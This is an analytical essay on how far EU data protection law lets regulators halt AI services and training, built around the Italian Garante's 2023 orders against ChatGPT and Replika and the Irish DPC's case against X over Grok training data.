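# What data protection enforcement shows about regulators' ability to halt frontier AI

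## What privacy regulators can order and what halting means

Data protection authorities enforce privacy law in the member states of the European Union. In March 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered the US company OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through its chatbot ChatGPT, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). Authorities elsewhere in Europe have since intervened against other AI services.

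These cases interest people outside privacy law because they are among the earliest in which a public body told an AI company to stop something and the company did. Many of these people worry about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large harm, such as mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. They want to know whether a regulator could act as quickly against a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Two newer events offer a comparison: the US order that took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, and the European Commission gaining powers over AI models under the EU's AI Act in August 2026.

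Privacy cases are imperfect evidence of regulators' ability to halt frontier AI, because privacy authorities can act only where personal data is involved, and mostly only within their own jurisdictions. The word "halt" is also used loosely. Journalists may report that a regulator halted a chatbot when it became unavailable in one country but the company kept training its successor.

### Why an AI service falls under privacy law

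The orders are based on the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Two definitions in its Article 4 largely determine what the law covers. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including a name, location data, an online identifier, or a remark about an unnamed person's illness that would let a reader identify them. Processing means any operation on such data, from collection and storage through use and disclosure to erasure, so it includes both deleting a customer list and training a model on one.

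The company that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and most of the duties fall on it. To process the data, it needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. The most important one for AI training is "legitimate interests", which allows processing that the company needs for a lawful purpose of its own, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override that purpose. The company must also tell people what it does with their data and keep the data accurate. A breach of any of these duties can give an authority reason to step in.

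These rules apply to AI services at several points. Developers train language models on huge quantities of text, much of it scraped from public websites, and that text contains information about many people. Users type things about themselves and their acquaintances into the chat window, and the company stores the conversations and may train on them. The model also produces statements about real people, some of them false. The Garante's complaint against OpenAI covered all of these areas. The Garante found that OpenAI had no proper legal ground for its training data and had not adequately informed users, and that the model's answers did not always match the facts.

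Whether a trained model contains personal data is a harder question. A model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that determine its answers, are not a database in which anyone can look up a name. In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the heads of the national authorities sit, and noted that the authorities had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that the answer depends on the model. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and researchers have in some cases extracted it.

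The Board therefore accepts a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model and that queries would produce such data, intentionally or not. The authority must judge both likelihoods against all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model tuned to mimic one person's voice clearly fails this test. For a general chatbot, the authority must examine the developer's evidence case by case, and the developer's claim that the model is anonymous is not enough.

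If a model's weights contain personal data, storing and running them is processing under the GDPR, and an authority can act against the model itself. If they do not, the GDPR does not apply to running the model as such, and the EDPB accepts that even unlawful training would not make the model's later operation unlawful. The authority would keep its powers over the original training and over any personal data users enter afterwards.

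The GDPR also has geographic limits. Under Article 3, it covers processing in the context of a company's activities at an establishment in the EU, wherever the computers are. It also covers companies with no EU establishment if they offer goods or services, including free ones, to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A US chatbot with Italian users is clearly covered, but a developer with neither offices nor users in Europe mostly falls outside the law, however capable its model. Article 2 also exempts purely personal or household activity, which probably includes a hobbyist running an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) on a home computer.

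### What an authority can order

Article 52 of the GDPR bars members of an authority from taking instructions from anybody, and Article 53 lets a government dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. Article 58 gives every authority the same powers to demand information, enter a company's premises and examine its equipment. It also gives each authority ten corrective powers, the first of which is to warn a company about processing that has not yet begun.

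The corrective power closest to a halt is the power in Article 58(2)(f) "to impose a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". An order under this power, or limitation order, can take effect immediately, as the Garante's did when OpenAI received it. A limitation order can cover any operation on personal data, which in principle includes collecting training text, training the model and answering users.

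A data protection authority can restrict the processing of personal data, but not a product as such. According to Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing operations* (2023), a law firm's analysis of the order, the Garante itself noted that OpenAI could still operate ChatGPT in Italy as long as it did not process personal data through it. That freedom is of little use for a chatbot, because the company cannot know in advance which users will type something personal. It could matter much more for other systems. For example, a model that searches computer code for security holes and handles no information about people could keep operating under even the strictest limitation order.

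Article 58 also gives an authority no power to disconnect a server or block a website itself. The authority issues orders, which the company carries out or refuses. Member states may add further powers in national law, and an authority can take an infringement to the courts.

Article 58(2)(g) lets an authority order a company to delete personal data and to notify anyone it has shared the data with. The EDPB's opinion lists possible measures for unlawful training: a fine, a temporary limitation on processing, erasure of the unlawful part of the dataset and, where that is impossible, erasure of the whole dataset or of the model itself. Before ordering the model erased, an authority has to weigh the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the volume of data and the technical and financial feasibility of the measure. It may also consider whether the developer could remedy the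 breach by retraining the model instead.

Erasing a developer's copies of a model does not remove copies held by others. The GDPR requires the developer to notify recipients of the erasure unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, which is roughly the position of a developer that has released its weights for anyone to download. Companies that build on someone else's model also have duties. According to the EDPB, such a company should check whether the developer trained the model unlawfully, and it can hardly claim ignorance once an authority or a court has found an infringement.

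Fines under Article 83 of the GDPR don't halt processing by themselves, but they back up regulators' other powers. A company that ignores a limitation order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €800 million. The same ceiling applies to processing without a legal ground. Companies talk more about fines than about orders, but IAPP's *Cease processing orders under the GDPR*, an article on remarks by Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, argues that an order to cease processing may affect an organisation as much as a fine, if not more.

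Article 78 guarantees companies the right to challenge any of these decisions in the courts of the authority's own country, and Article 58 makes every power subject to due process.

### Which authority may act, and how fast

Article 55 of the GDPR confines each authority to the territory of its own member state. When a company operates across borders, Article 56 makes the authority in the country of its main establishment the lead authority, which takes charge of the company's cross-border processing and is its only point of contact. The main establishment is the company's central administration in the Union, unless another office there makes the decisions about data and has the power to carry them out. Most US and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, so Ireland's DPC is the lead authority in a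 large share of the relevant cases. A company with no establishment in the Union has no lead authority, and every national authority can act against it in its own country.

A lead authority's decision has the widest reach in the system, because the company must comply in all its establishments in the Union, but the process can be slow. The lead authority must send a draft to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB. The Board has one month to decide, which it can extend by another, and then has two more weeks if it fails to reach a two-thirds majority. The lead authority then has up to a month to issue the final decision. A contested case can take about four and a half months from the draft, and the GDPR sets no fixed limit on the investigation that comes before it.

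Article 66 of the GDPR provides an urgency procedure for exceptional circumstances. An authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights may immediately adopt provisional measures without going through the lead authority. These measures apply only on its own territory and for no more than three months, so a provisional ban can expire before the ordinary procedure produces a replacement. To avoid a gap, the authority can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board must adopt within two weeks by simple majority. Any authority can also request one when the competent authority has failed to act in an urgent situation.

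Hamburg's privacy commissioner tried the procedure against Facebook. On 10 May 2021 he provisionally banned the company from using the data of WhatsApp users in Germany for its own purposes, although Ireland was the lead authority, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. Hamburg then asked the Board to order final measures. The Board declined, in what SCL's *EDPB adopts urgent binding decision regarding Facebook Ireland case* (2021) describes as the first decision of its kind, so nothing extended Hamburg's ban beyond its three months.

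Some of this law may soon change. On 21 October 2026 the EU member states agreed a negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The privacy group noyb, whose account The Paypers follows, objects most to a new Article 88bis. On its reading, companies that build or use AI would be presumed to have a legitimate interest that overrides the interests of the people whose data they use. An authority that wanted to stop a training run because it lacked a legal ground would then have a weaker case.

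Reports differ on whether the text also narrows the definition of personal data. The Paypers reports that it does, while The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports, from the Council's announcement, that the definition stays. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) suggests how both could be partly right. The definition would remain, but a new Article 25a would explain when pseudonymised data (data that identifies someone only with the help of extra information) is personal. The same file could be personal data for the company that holds the key but fall outside the law for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The European Parliament has yet to settle its position, and the existing GDPR applies until the Parliament and the Council agree.

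### Six things an order might stop

An AI company does several things with a model, and an order can stop one while the rest continue. The table lists six of these activities, each with a question that distinguishes it from the next.

| What stops | What that means | How to tell it from the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Service in one country | People there lose access and everyone else keeps it | Can a user across the border still log in? If nobody anywhere can, the stop is worldwide |
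| Service worldwide | No customer anywhere can use the model | Has the product gone? If customers still have it and only some of the data is off limits, the stop covers a data source |
| Use of one data source | The developer must leave out one body of data, such as the posts of one platform's European users | Can the developer keep training on other data? If it cannot, the training run has stopped |
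| A training run | The developer stops training the model on any data | Can staff still run the version that exists? If they cannot, internal use has stopped |
| The developer's internal use | Neither staff nor the company's own software can run the model | Could the company switch the model back on from stored files? If only new training would bring it back, the weights have gone |
| The continued existence of the weights | The developer deletes every copy of the trained parameters it holds | Last row |

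The rows are not ranked by severity. A company that withdraws a model from all customers worldwide may still use it internally, for instance to write code for the next model. Deleting the weights ends both service and internal use of that model, but the developer keeps its training data and know-how and can train another. If the model is open-weight, copies that other people have downloaded remain available whatever the developer does.

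The GDPR's powers suit some of these six things better than others. A limitation order from a national authority is well suited to stopping service in one country. It is even better suited to stopping the use of a single data source, because the law regulates the processing of personal data. An authority can halt a training run as long as the run uses personal data, but a developer that could remove the data would be free to resume. The powers are poorly suited to halting internal use if staff use the model for tasks that involve no personal data and the weights count as anonymous.

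No article provides for a worldwide stop of a service, but an authority may be able to bring one about indirectly. If it relied on the EDPB's reading of the law to order a developer to erase a model, and the developer obeyed, the service would end everywhere. This seems to be the only route to a worldwide stop, and it depends on the measure that the EDPB hedges most heavily.

### The hopeful and the sceptical argument

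People draw opposite lessons from the privacy cases. The hopeful argument runs:

1. A small national authority got ChatGPT switched off across a whole country within days.
2. The causes of OpenAI's compliance would also hold for a frontier system.
3. A stop of that kind reduces the danger that matters.
4. So regulators can halt frontier AI.

At the time, Dessislava Savova of Clifford Chance told Reuters that the GDPR "does offer tools for the regulators to be involved", and her firm's analysis described the Garante's habit of stopping the processing first and investigating later as an effective way to get companies talking. These are much weaker claims than the fourth line above, which follows from them only if all three premises are true.

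The first premise is a matter of record, but the record has to establish what was switched off and who made that choice. The second depends on why OpenAI complied. It may have feared the fine, wanted to keep its European customers, or disliked the publicity. Geoblocking, which means refusing service to users whose internet address appears to be in a given country, also costs a company little when the country is one of many. A company that had to withdraw its best model everywhere, with competitors close behind, would have much more to lose. The third premise depends on where the danger is. Blocking Italy reduces the risk that a user there gets help with a cyberattack, at least until he finds another way in, but it does not reduce the risk from what a model does inside the developer's own network.

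The sceptical argument is shorter:

1. People got round the orders, or the orders lapsed, or courts annulled them.
2. The same failures would afflict any regulator.
3. So no regulator can halt frontier AI.

The best-known evidence for the sceptical view is in *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, by the law professors Pollicino and De Gregorio, which cites reports that downloads of VPNs, programs that make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 400% in Italy after news of the ban. Sceptics can also point to the three-month limit in Article 66 and the court ruling against the Garante's later fine on OpenAI. Pollicino and De Gregorio stop well short of the sceptical conclusion. They doubted that the ban was effective or proportionate, and they wanted European authorities to coordinate more and to talk to the company earlier.

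The sceptical argument depends most on its second premise, because the failures have different causes. People can use VPNs to get around any government's attempt to block a service within its borders. The three-month limit comes from one article of one law, and a legislature could write a different one. An annulment depends on the court and the case. The argument also rests on the unstated assumption that a stop some people evade is not a stop. Whether that is true depends on the purpose of the stop. A privacy regulator may be satisfied if most Italians' data is safe, but someone who fears that a single determined user could get a weapon will not be.

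Both conclusions could be false. Regulators might be able to stop some of the six things in the table but not others, so there would be no single answer to whether they can halt frontier AI. The evidence from 2023 to 2026 tests each premise separately. If a company ignored an order and kept its service running, that would count against the idea that OpenAI's reasons for complying carry over to other companies. A regulator elsewhere whose stop held across borders would count against the idea that every regulator must fail as the privacy authorities are said to have failed.

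## How quickly AI services stopped when ordered

People who cite the Italian case usually mean that ChatGPT went offline within days of the Garante's order. It did, but the whole affair ran for more than a year and a half, and those days cover only one part of it. There are four intervals to measure:

- Hazard to order: the time between a danger arising and a regulator issuing an order about it.
- Order to compliance: the time the company takes to stop what it has to stop.
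- Compliance to lifting: how long the stop lasts before the regulator lifts or suspends it.
- Order to final judgment: the time until somebody settles whether the regulator was right. The regulator decides first, at the end of its investigation, and a court may decide again on appeal.

If one of these intervals is short, the others may still be long, because different people control them. The time from hazard to order depends on when the regulator finds out and how much procedure it has to follow before acting. The time from order to compliance is mostly up to the company. The time from compliance to lifting depends on how hard the problem is to fix and what the regulator will accept as a fix. A company that can switch off its service in a whole country within an hour may need a year to repair the fault behind the order. The time from order to final judgment depends on investigators, lawyers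 and judges.

Shortening one interval can also lengthen another. A regulator that skips the hearing issues its order sooner, but it has to do most of its investigating afterwards, against a company that now has a reason to fight. A short stop suits people who want the service back, but anyone who thinks the service is dangerous would want it to stay off until the danger has passed.

### From the leak to the order

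On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations instead of their own. It also exposed the names and email addresses of subscribers to the paid version, ChatGPT Plus, along with the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. OpenAI traced the bug to an open-source software library and said it had fixed the problem the same day. These details come from the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed its investigation.

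The Garante learned of the leak from the press. OpenAI had reported it to Ireland's DPC on 23 March, because it was about to set up an Irish subsidiary and assumed that the DPC would pass the report on. On 24 March OpenAI wrote to the users who might be affected, 440 of them in Italy. The Garante, which received no notification, later charged OpenAI with breaching the GDPR's duty to notify the competent authority within 72 hours.

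On 30 March, ten days after the leak, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed order no. 112, a temporary limitation on processing the personal data of people in Italy. He could move so quickly because he acted alone. The Garante's internal rules let the president adopt an urgent measure when its governing panel cannot meet in time, but the measure lapses unless the panel ratifies it at its next meeting, which must take place within thirty days. The panel ratified the order on 8 April.

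The Garante did not hear OpenAI before issuing the order. It invited the company to explain itself within 20 days of receiving the order, by which time the limitation would already be in force. Carlo Blengino objected on the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre at the Polytechnic University of Turin, that the Garante's president had claimed extraordinary urgency without giving reasons.

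The text supports him. Besides the missing legal ground, missing information and inaccurate answers already described, the order rests on OpenAI's failure to check users' ages, as translated in Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*, an unofficial side-by-side comparison of two machine translations. OpenAI's terms limited the service to people aged 13 and over, but without age checks, children could receive unsuitable answers.

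The Garante did not cite the leak as a ground for its order. OpenAI had already fixed the bug, and the four faults in the order had existed since OpenAI launched the public service on 30 November 2022. Counting from the launch, the order came 120 days after the hazard began, and the Garante held that the training had begun well before the launch. The leak seems to have mattered mainly because it drew attention. Liguori and Foco list it alongside the months of media coverage that led the Garante to open its urgent investigation.

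Both figures are correct, but they measure different periods. The Garante acted ten days after newspapers reported a problem, while the 120 days include the time before any authority was looking. When millions of people use a product, somebody will usually notice a fault and tell a journalist. Outsiders have no way to notice a fault in a model that only the developer's staff can use, so ten days is a poor guide to how soon a regulator would act on such a fault.

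The Garante was also lucky with its timing. OpenAI formally created OpenAI Ireland Ltd a few days after it learned of the leak, but the Garante considered that the company had no establishment in the EU at the time of the events. The Garante could therefore act on its own, because there was no lead authority to defer to. If OpenAI had already been running its European business from Dublin, the Garante would have had to wait for the DPC or justify using the urgency procedure, which has a three-month limit.

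### From the order to the block

OpenAI received the order on 31 March, according to Blengino. By 1 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (the Garante is independent of the government) and would stop offering ChatGPT in Italy immediately, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). OpenAI therefore complied within a day or two of the date on the order, and within about a day of receiving it.

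How fully OpenAI complied is less clear. The Garante had limited the processing of data about everybody in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT but whose names were in the training text. Within a day, OpenAI took the easy step of blocking users in Italy, though some got back in with VPNs. The block could not stop ChatGPT from telling a user in France something false about a person in Milan, which, strictly, was also processing of an Italian resident's data.

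The Garante did not pursue the point, and the two sides began talking almost at once. OpenAI emailed on 3 April to offer a meeting. On 5 April its top managers met the panel by videoconference, and in letters of 6 and 7 April it promised to cooperate and asked the Garante to revoke the order. On 11 April, twelve days after the first order, the Garante issued order no. 114, which set its terms for letting ChatGPT back.

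### The nine conditions

The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April, and the limitation would be suspended from the day it did. The other two had later deadlines and did not have to be met before the service returned. The right-hand column of the table compares each condition's wording with what OpenAI told the Garante and how the Garante replied.

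| Condition and deadline | What OpenAI did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice telling users and non-users how it uses their data for training (30 April) | Published a privacy policy on training, with an explanation in its help centre | Yes |
| 2. Give people in Italy, users or not, a tool to object to its use of data about them obtained from third parties (30 April) | Added an online form for European users and a dedicated email address | Yes |
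| 3. Give them a tool to have false data about them corrected or, if that is technically impossible, erased (30 April) | Said that it was still researching correction, and took requests by email or through the same form | In part |
| 4. Show the notice before registration, and to existing users when they first return (30 April) | Put links on the home, log-in and registration pages and showed existing users a pop-up window | Yes |
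| 5. Stop relying on contract as the legal ground for training on users' data, and rely on consent or legitimate interests (30 April) | Chose legitimate interests | Yes |
| 6. Give users in Italy a tool to object to training on their own chats (30 April) | Added an opt-out form | Yes |
| 7. Ask for users' ages and keep minors out on that basis (30 April) | Refused anyone who gave an age under 13, and admitted those aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had agreed | Loosely |
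| 8. Submit a plan for real age verification (31 May) and start applying it (30 September) | Sent a list of options on 31 May and named a contractor on 29 September | Late |
| 9. Run an information campaign on television, radio, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante (15 May) | Placed an interview and notices in newspapers without agreeing them first | No |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT came back in Italy the same day, two days before the deadline, after a block of 27 or 28 days. Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) reported an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had "addressed or clarified" the issues. This was more cautious than OpenAI's statement, as reported in Fortune (2023), that it had fulfilled the conditions.

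The visible changes were to the website around the model. According to Lewis Silkin's (2023) summary of the Garante's announcement, a new information page told users and non-users which personal data OpenAI uses to train its models. New users had to give a date of birth. The opt-out form was open to all European users, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes, although the Garante had asked for it only for people connecting from Italy.

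Only the third condition applied to the model's output. It was also the only one of the first seven that OpenAI could not meet as written, because the model's weights contain no separate entry for each person to edit. In November 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that it corrected errors where it could, for example by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), and otherwise kept the person's information out of the model's answers altogether.

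The ban ended quickly because the Garante had asked mostly for things that lawyers and web developers can produce in under three weeks. Even the fifth condition, on the legal ground for training, only required OpenAI to choose a ground and publish it, not to change its training, and the Garante left open whether the ground was valid. If a regulator instead wanted proof that a model would not help anyone attack a power grid, the request would be much more like the third condition than the others, and the length of the ban would depend on research with no set completion date.

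### What happened to the last two conditions

The Garante had much less leverage over OpenAI once ChatGPT was back. On 15 May OpenAI reported that it had run the information campaign. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, had given an interview to *La Repubblica*. The company had also bought space in the print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, put a page on its website and begun work on an educational video.

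Three days later the Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. It gave the company until 19 May to submit a proper plan. OpenAI asked for more time and on 23 May offered to arrange messages on national television and radio. On 22 June the Garante replied that it did not have enough information to judge the social media part. It found the press and television plans below expectations and unlikely to reach the intended public, and it refused to let OpenAI use the Garante's logo.

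Age verification was also delayed. On 31 May, when the plan was due, OpenAI sent five possible methods, including Italy's public digital identity system and a credit card check, and pointed out that European authorities had no common position. The Garante replied that OpenAI was responsible for choosing. On 29 September, one day before the checks were due to start, OpenAI announced that it had chosen Yoti, a company that checks ages online. Yoti would estimate a user's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years, or check an identity document, and would tell OpenAI only the result. After a short trial, OpenAI changed the methods, adding a check in which Yoti asks the user's bank to authorise a payment of £0.30. It described the new version to the Garante on 20 November, almost seven months after the service had returned.

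In order no. 114, the Garante had reserved the right to intervene again, urgently if necessary, if OpenAI carried out the measures badly. It responded to these shortcomings with letters, and Italians went on using ChatGPT. It could have kept the block in place until OpenAI met all nine conditions. That would have maintained the pressure, but the ban would have lasted at least until the autumn over a newspaper campaign and an age check.

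### From the order to a decision

Meanwhile, the Garante investigated OpenAI. It sent questions on 4 April 2023, which OpenAI answered on 19 May, and more on 6 October, which OpenAI answered on 20 November. The Garante notified OpenAI of the formal charges on 26 January 2024, nearly ten months after ordering it to stop. OpenAI filed its defence on 11 March. The Garante adopted its final decision, which included a fine, on 2 November 2024, 583 days after the order. A court later annulled the fine.

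Much of OpenAI's defence consisted of points it might have made before the order if the Garante had asked. It argued that it had launched ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected a mass consumer product. In its view, the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered the preview and used it as a service. OpenAI had started documenting its legitimate interests on 11 January 2023, finished a draft on 24 February and mentioned them in its privacy notice on 14 March, two weeks before the order.

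The Garante was not persuaded. It held that OpenAI needed a legal ground before it began processing, and by 30 November 2022 at the latest. The draft did not show that OpenAI had assessed the question by then, and the fuller assessment, which OpenAI produced only on request, was undated. In its letter of 6 April 2023, OpenAI had cited both legitimate interests and contract, which the Garante took as a sign that the company had not thought the matter through.

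Whichever side is right, that argument depends on documents and dates, most of which a prior hearing could have brought out. But a hearing would have taken time. OpenAI needed 45 days to answer the Garante's first set of questions, so if the Garante had waited for those answers before issuing its order, ChatGPT would have stayed online in Italy until at least the middle of May. A regulator that acts first avoids this delay but gives up the prior hearing, and that choice is easier to defend when delay could do serious harm and the stop is easy to reverse.

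### Replika and Clothoff

The Garante had already stopped one other chatbot that year, Replika. On 2 February 2023, Stanzione used the same emergency power against Luka, the US company behind it (*Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, 2023). The app creates a "virtual friend" that users can set up as a friend, a romantic partner or a mentor. The Garante relied on journalists' tests of the app, app store reviews and its own checks. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and it did not block people who said they were under age. Some reviewers complained of sexually inappropriate messages. The Garante was also concerned about emotionally fragile adults, since Luka advertised the app as a way to improve one's mood and calm anxiety.

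Luka also complied, writing on 3 March that it had promptly blocked access from Italy through both the app and the website. The exact date of the block is not known, but it came at most 29 days after the order, and Luka's account suggests it came much sooner.

Luka waited far longer than OpenAI for terms for resuming service. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Luka asked the Garante on 31 March and again on 26 April to lift the order. After a hearing on 31 May, the Garante agreed on 22 June to suspend the order conditionally. That was 140 days after the order, compared with twelve days for OpenAI.

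Part of the difference is that Luka took eight weeks to ask, while OpenAI asked within one. The remedy was probably also harder to agree on because the Garante's complaint concerned the product's purpose. Luka offered to end sexual conversations for users in Italy and to run a free and a paid version there. The paid version would include romantic but not sexual content, and the payment card would be a further age check.

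The Garante's six conditions included an age gate and a "cooling-off period", which stops a child whom the app has just turned away from immediately trying again with a different birthday. On 14 July Luka reported that all the measures were ready, including a 24-hour cooling-off period, and that it would switch them on when the service reopened. Replika was therefore still blocked in Italy on that date. The date of its return is not known.

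The Garante charged Luka in February 2024, and Luka did not reply. In April 2025, 798 days after the order, the Garante found that Luka had committed the violations alleged in February 2023 and fined it €5 million. Luka appealed. The Garante's *AI* (2025), a press release of May 2025, adds that the age checks Luka was using by then were still deficient in several respects, nearly two years after the Garante had set its terms for reopening. In this case too, the suspension did not guarantee that the company would fix the fault.

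In between, Luka had argued that the Garante was the wrong authority because Luka had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority the lead. The Garante rejected this because Luka provided no documents, did not name the Dutch company, and described itself in its terms of service as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. A company that could document its EU establishment might have succeeded with the same argument.

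In October 2025 the Garante also acted against Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images from photographs of clothed people. The dates needed to measure its intervals are not known. The table compares the three services, with intervals in days.

| Service and date of order | Hazard to order | Order to compliance | Compliance to lifting | Order to final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 March 2023 | 10 from the leak, 120 from the launch | 1–2 | 27–28 | 583 to the Garante's decision; a court later annulled the fine |
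| Replika, 2 February 2023 | Not known | 29 at most | At least 133; date of return not known | 798 to the Garante's decision; appeal pending in May 2025 |
| Clothoff, October 2025 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

The two cases with dates suggest that a company can leave a national market quickly when it wants to. But these are only two cases, and both involved consumer chatbots from US companies that chose to cooperate. They do not show what happens when a company does not want to leave. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing of Italian users' personal data* describes the Garante's urgent order of 30 January 2025 against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. That order was aimed at companies with less obvious reasons to cooperate.

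### Why OpenAI complied so fast

In his message, Altman gave deference as the reason, and he may have meant it. The company also had more practical reasons, though how much each mattered can only be inferred.

OpenAI could easily block Italy because geoblocking requires no change to the model and no new training. It lifted the block just as easily four weeks later, and its other markets stayed open in the meantime.

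OpenAI also wanted to operate in Italy and the rest of Europe. It was setting up its Irish subsidiary when the order arrived, and within about a week it asked the Garante to revoke the order. A company planning to do business across the EU for years has little to gain from defying the first European regulator to challenge it. Other authorities were watching, and the European Data Protection Board soon set up a task force on ChatGPT.

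In its order, the Italian regulator reminded OpenAI that ignoring it could lead to an administrative fine and to criminal punishment under Section 170 of Italy's privacy code. The GDPR's fixed €20 million ceiling on fines falls hardest on small firms such as Luka. Compared with these penalties, losing Italian users for a month costs very little.

Publicity is the hardest reason to measure. The order made news around the world, and open defiance would have brought much worse coverage of a company that had become famous only four months earlier. Complying let OpenAI present itself as reasonable, and when the service came back, the Garante acknowledged the company's "steps forward" and said it hoped for more.

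The Garante had little means of forcing OpenAI to comply, since the company had no office in Italy for inspectors to visit. If OpenAI had kept serving Italian users, the Garante would have had to pursue fines and criminal proceedings against a company abroad, which would have taken months at least. OpenAI's compliance within a day or two therefore reflects its willingness much more than the Garante's power.

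### A developer in a race

Some of these reasons would also apply to a developer competing to build the most capable model, as long as the order covered only the service in one country. Blocking that country would still cost the company little revenue, and it would keep what it needs to compete: its training runs, its staff's own use of the model, and its customers elsewhere.

A developer's incentives change if the order covers training or internal use, because it cannot comply by blocking users in one country. Losing Italian users for 28 days did not slow OpenAI's research, but stopping training or internal use for that long could let a rival take the lead. OpenAI's wish to stay in the market pushed it towards compliance in 2023. The same wish could lead a developer to resist an order to stop training or internal use, if it believes that falling behind would shut it out of every market.

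Fines would also deter less, because they are capped at 4% of a company's current turnover, while the value of winning the race lies in what the company hopes to earn later. A developer that expects its revenue to multiply might treat the fine as a cost of staying ahead. Criminal liability is harder to treat that way because it can attach to individuals, but an Italian prosecutor has limited means of reaching an executive in California.

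Publicity might still work, though less reliably. In 2023 OpenAI's critics mostly agreed with the Garante. If a developer can argue that a stop would benefit a foreign competitor, it can make that argument to the press, and some politicians will repeat it.

A developer racing its rivals might still stop at once if it believed that they had to stop too, or if what the model had done frightened its own staff. The Italian cases are no evidence either way, because the Garante never asked anyone to give up a lead.

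### Services that people depend on

ChatGPT had been available for 120 days when Italy lost access to it. Some people had built it into their work, but the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, could order an immediate stop without having to consider whether a hospital would lose a system it urgently needed. The two orders took effect as soon as the company received them, so users got no notice.

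Suddenly stopping a model that runs inside hospital software, banks or an electricity network would itself be hazardous. The company would have good reason to ask for a transition period, and a sensible regulator would often grant one. The time from order to compliance would then grow from a day to weeks or months without anyone defying the order. The time from hazard to order might grow as well, because a regulator that knows a stop will do harm will want better evidence before ordering one.

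A regulator could reduce that disruption by stopping only part of a service. Luka voluntarily closed sexual conversations to new users but left them open to people who had been active on 1 February 2023. A regulator could similarly bar new customers immediately and give existing ones a deadline to move elsewhere. That would limit the spread of a dangerous model, but it would do little if the model were already dangerous in the hands of existing users.

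## What was stopped when AI training was paused

A regulator can also leave a service running and restrict the data the developer trains on. Ireland's DPC has done this several times since 2024, usually by asking. In each case the company gave up one body of personal data and could keep training on the rest, though headlines tend to call this a halt to AI training. Neither the DPC nor any of the companies has announced that a model was deleted or a training run ended.

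### X and the High Court

On 7 May 2024, X (formerly Twitter) started processing its European users' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Users could opt out by unticking a box in their privacy settings, but CPO Magazine reported that the box did not appear until 16 July and that X did not offer it to everyone at once.

The DPC, X's lead authority, told the court that it had asked X to stop processing the posts or postpone the next version of Grok, and that X had refused both, The Journal (2024) reported. The DPC then used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask the High Court to order a company to suspend, restrict or stop processing personal data when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The DPC had never used the section before, and no lead authority had taken such a step, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s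 agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

X denied breaking the law and called the orders "draconian", arguing that they would stop it from running essential functions of the platform in Europe. It may have been right about the effect, because the DPC wanted to restrict the use of personal data to develop any machine learning system, which presumably included the software that chooses which posts people see.

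The case came before Ms Justice Leonie Reynolds on 8 August. That day, X gave the court an undertaking to suspend its use of certain posts. An undertaking is a formal promise that the court can punish a company for breaking. On 4 September X made the undertaking permanent. The judge then struck out the case, ending it without a ruling on whether X had broken the law. The table compares what the DPC wanted with what X promised. The European Economic Area (EEA) is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

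| | What the DPC wanted | What X promised |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data | X's users | X's users in the EU and EEA |
| Which data | Personal data, with no dates in the court reports | Public posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024 |
| Which AI systems | Any machine learning, large language or other AI system that X used | Grok |
| The next version of Grok | A later launch, which the DPC requested before going to court | Nothing |
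| Models already trained on the data | No request reported | Nothing |

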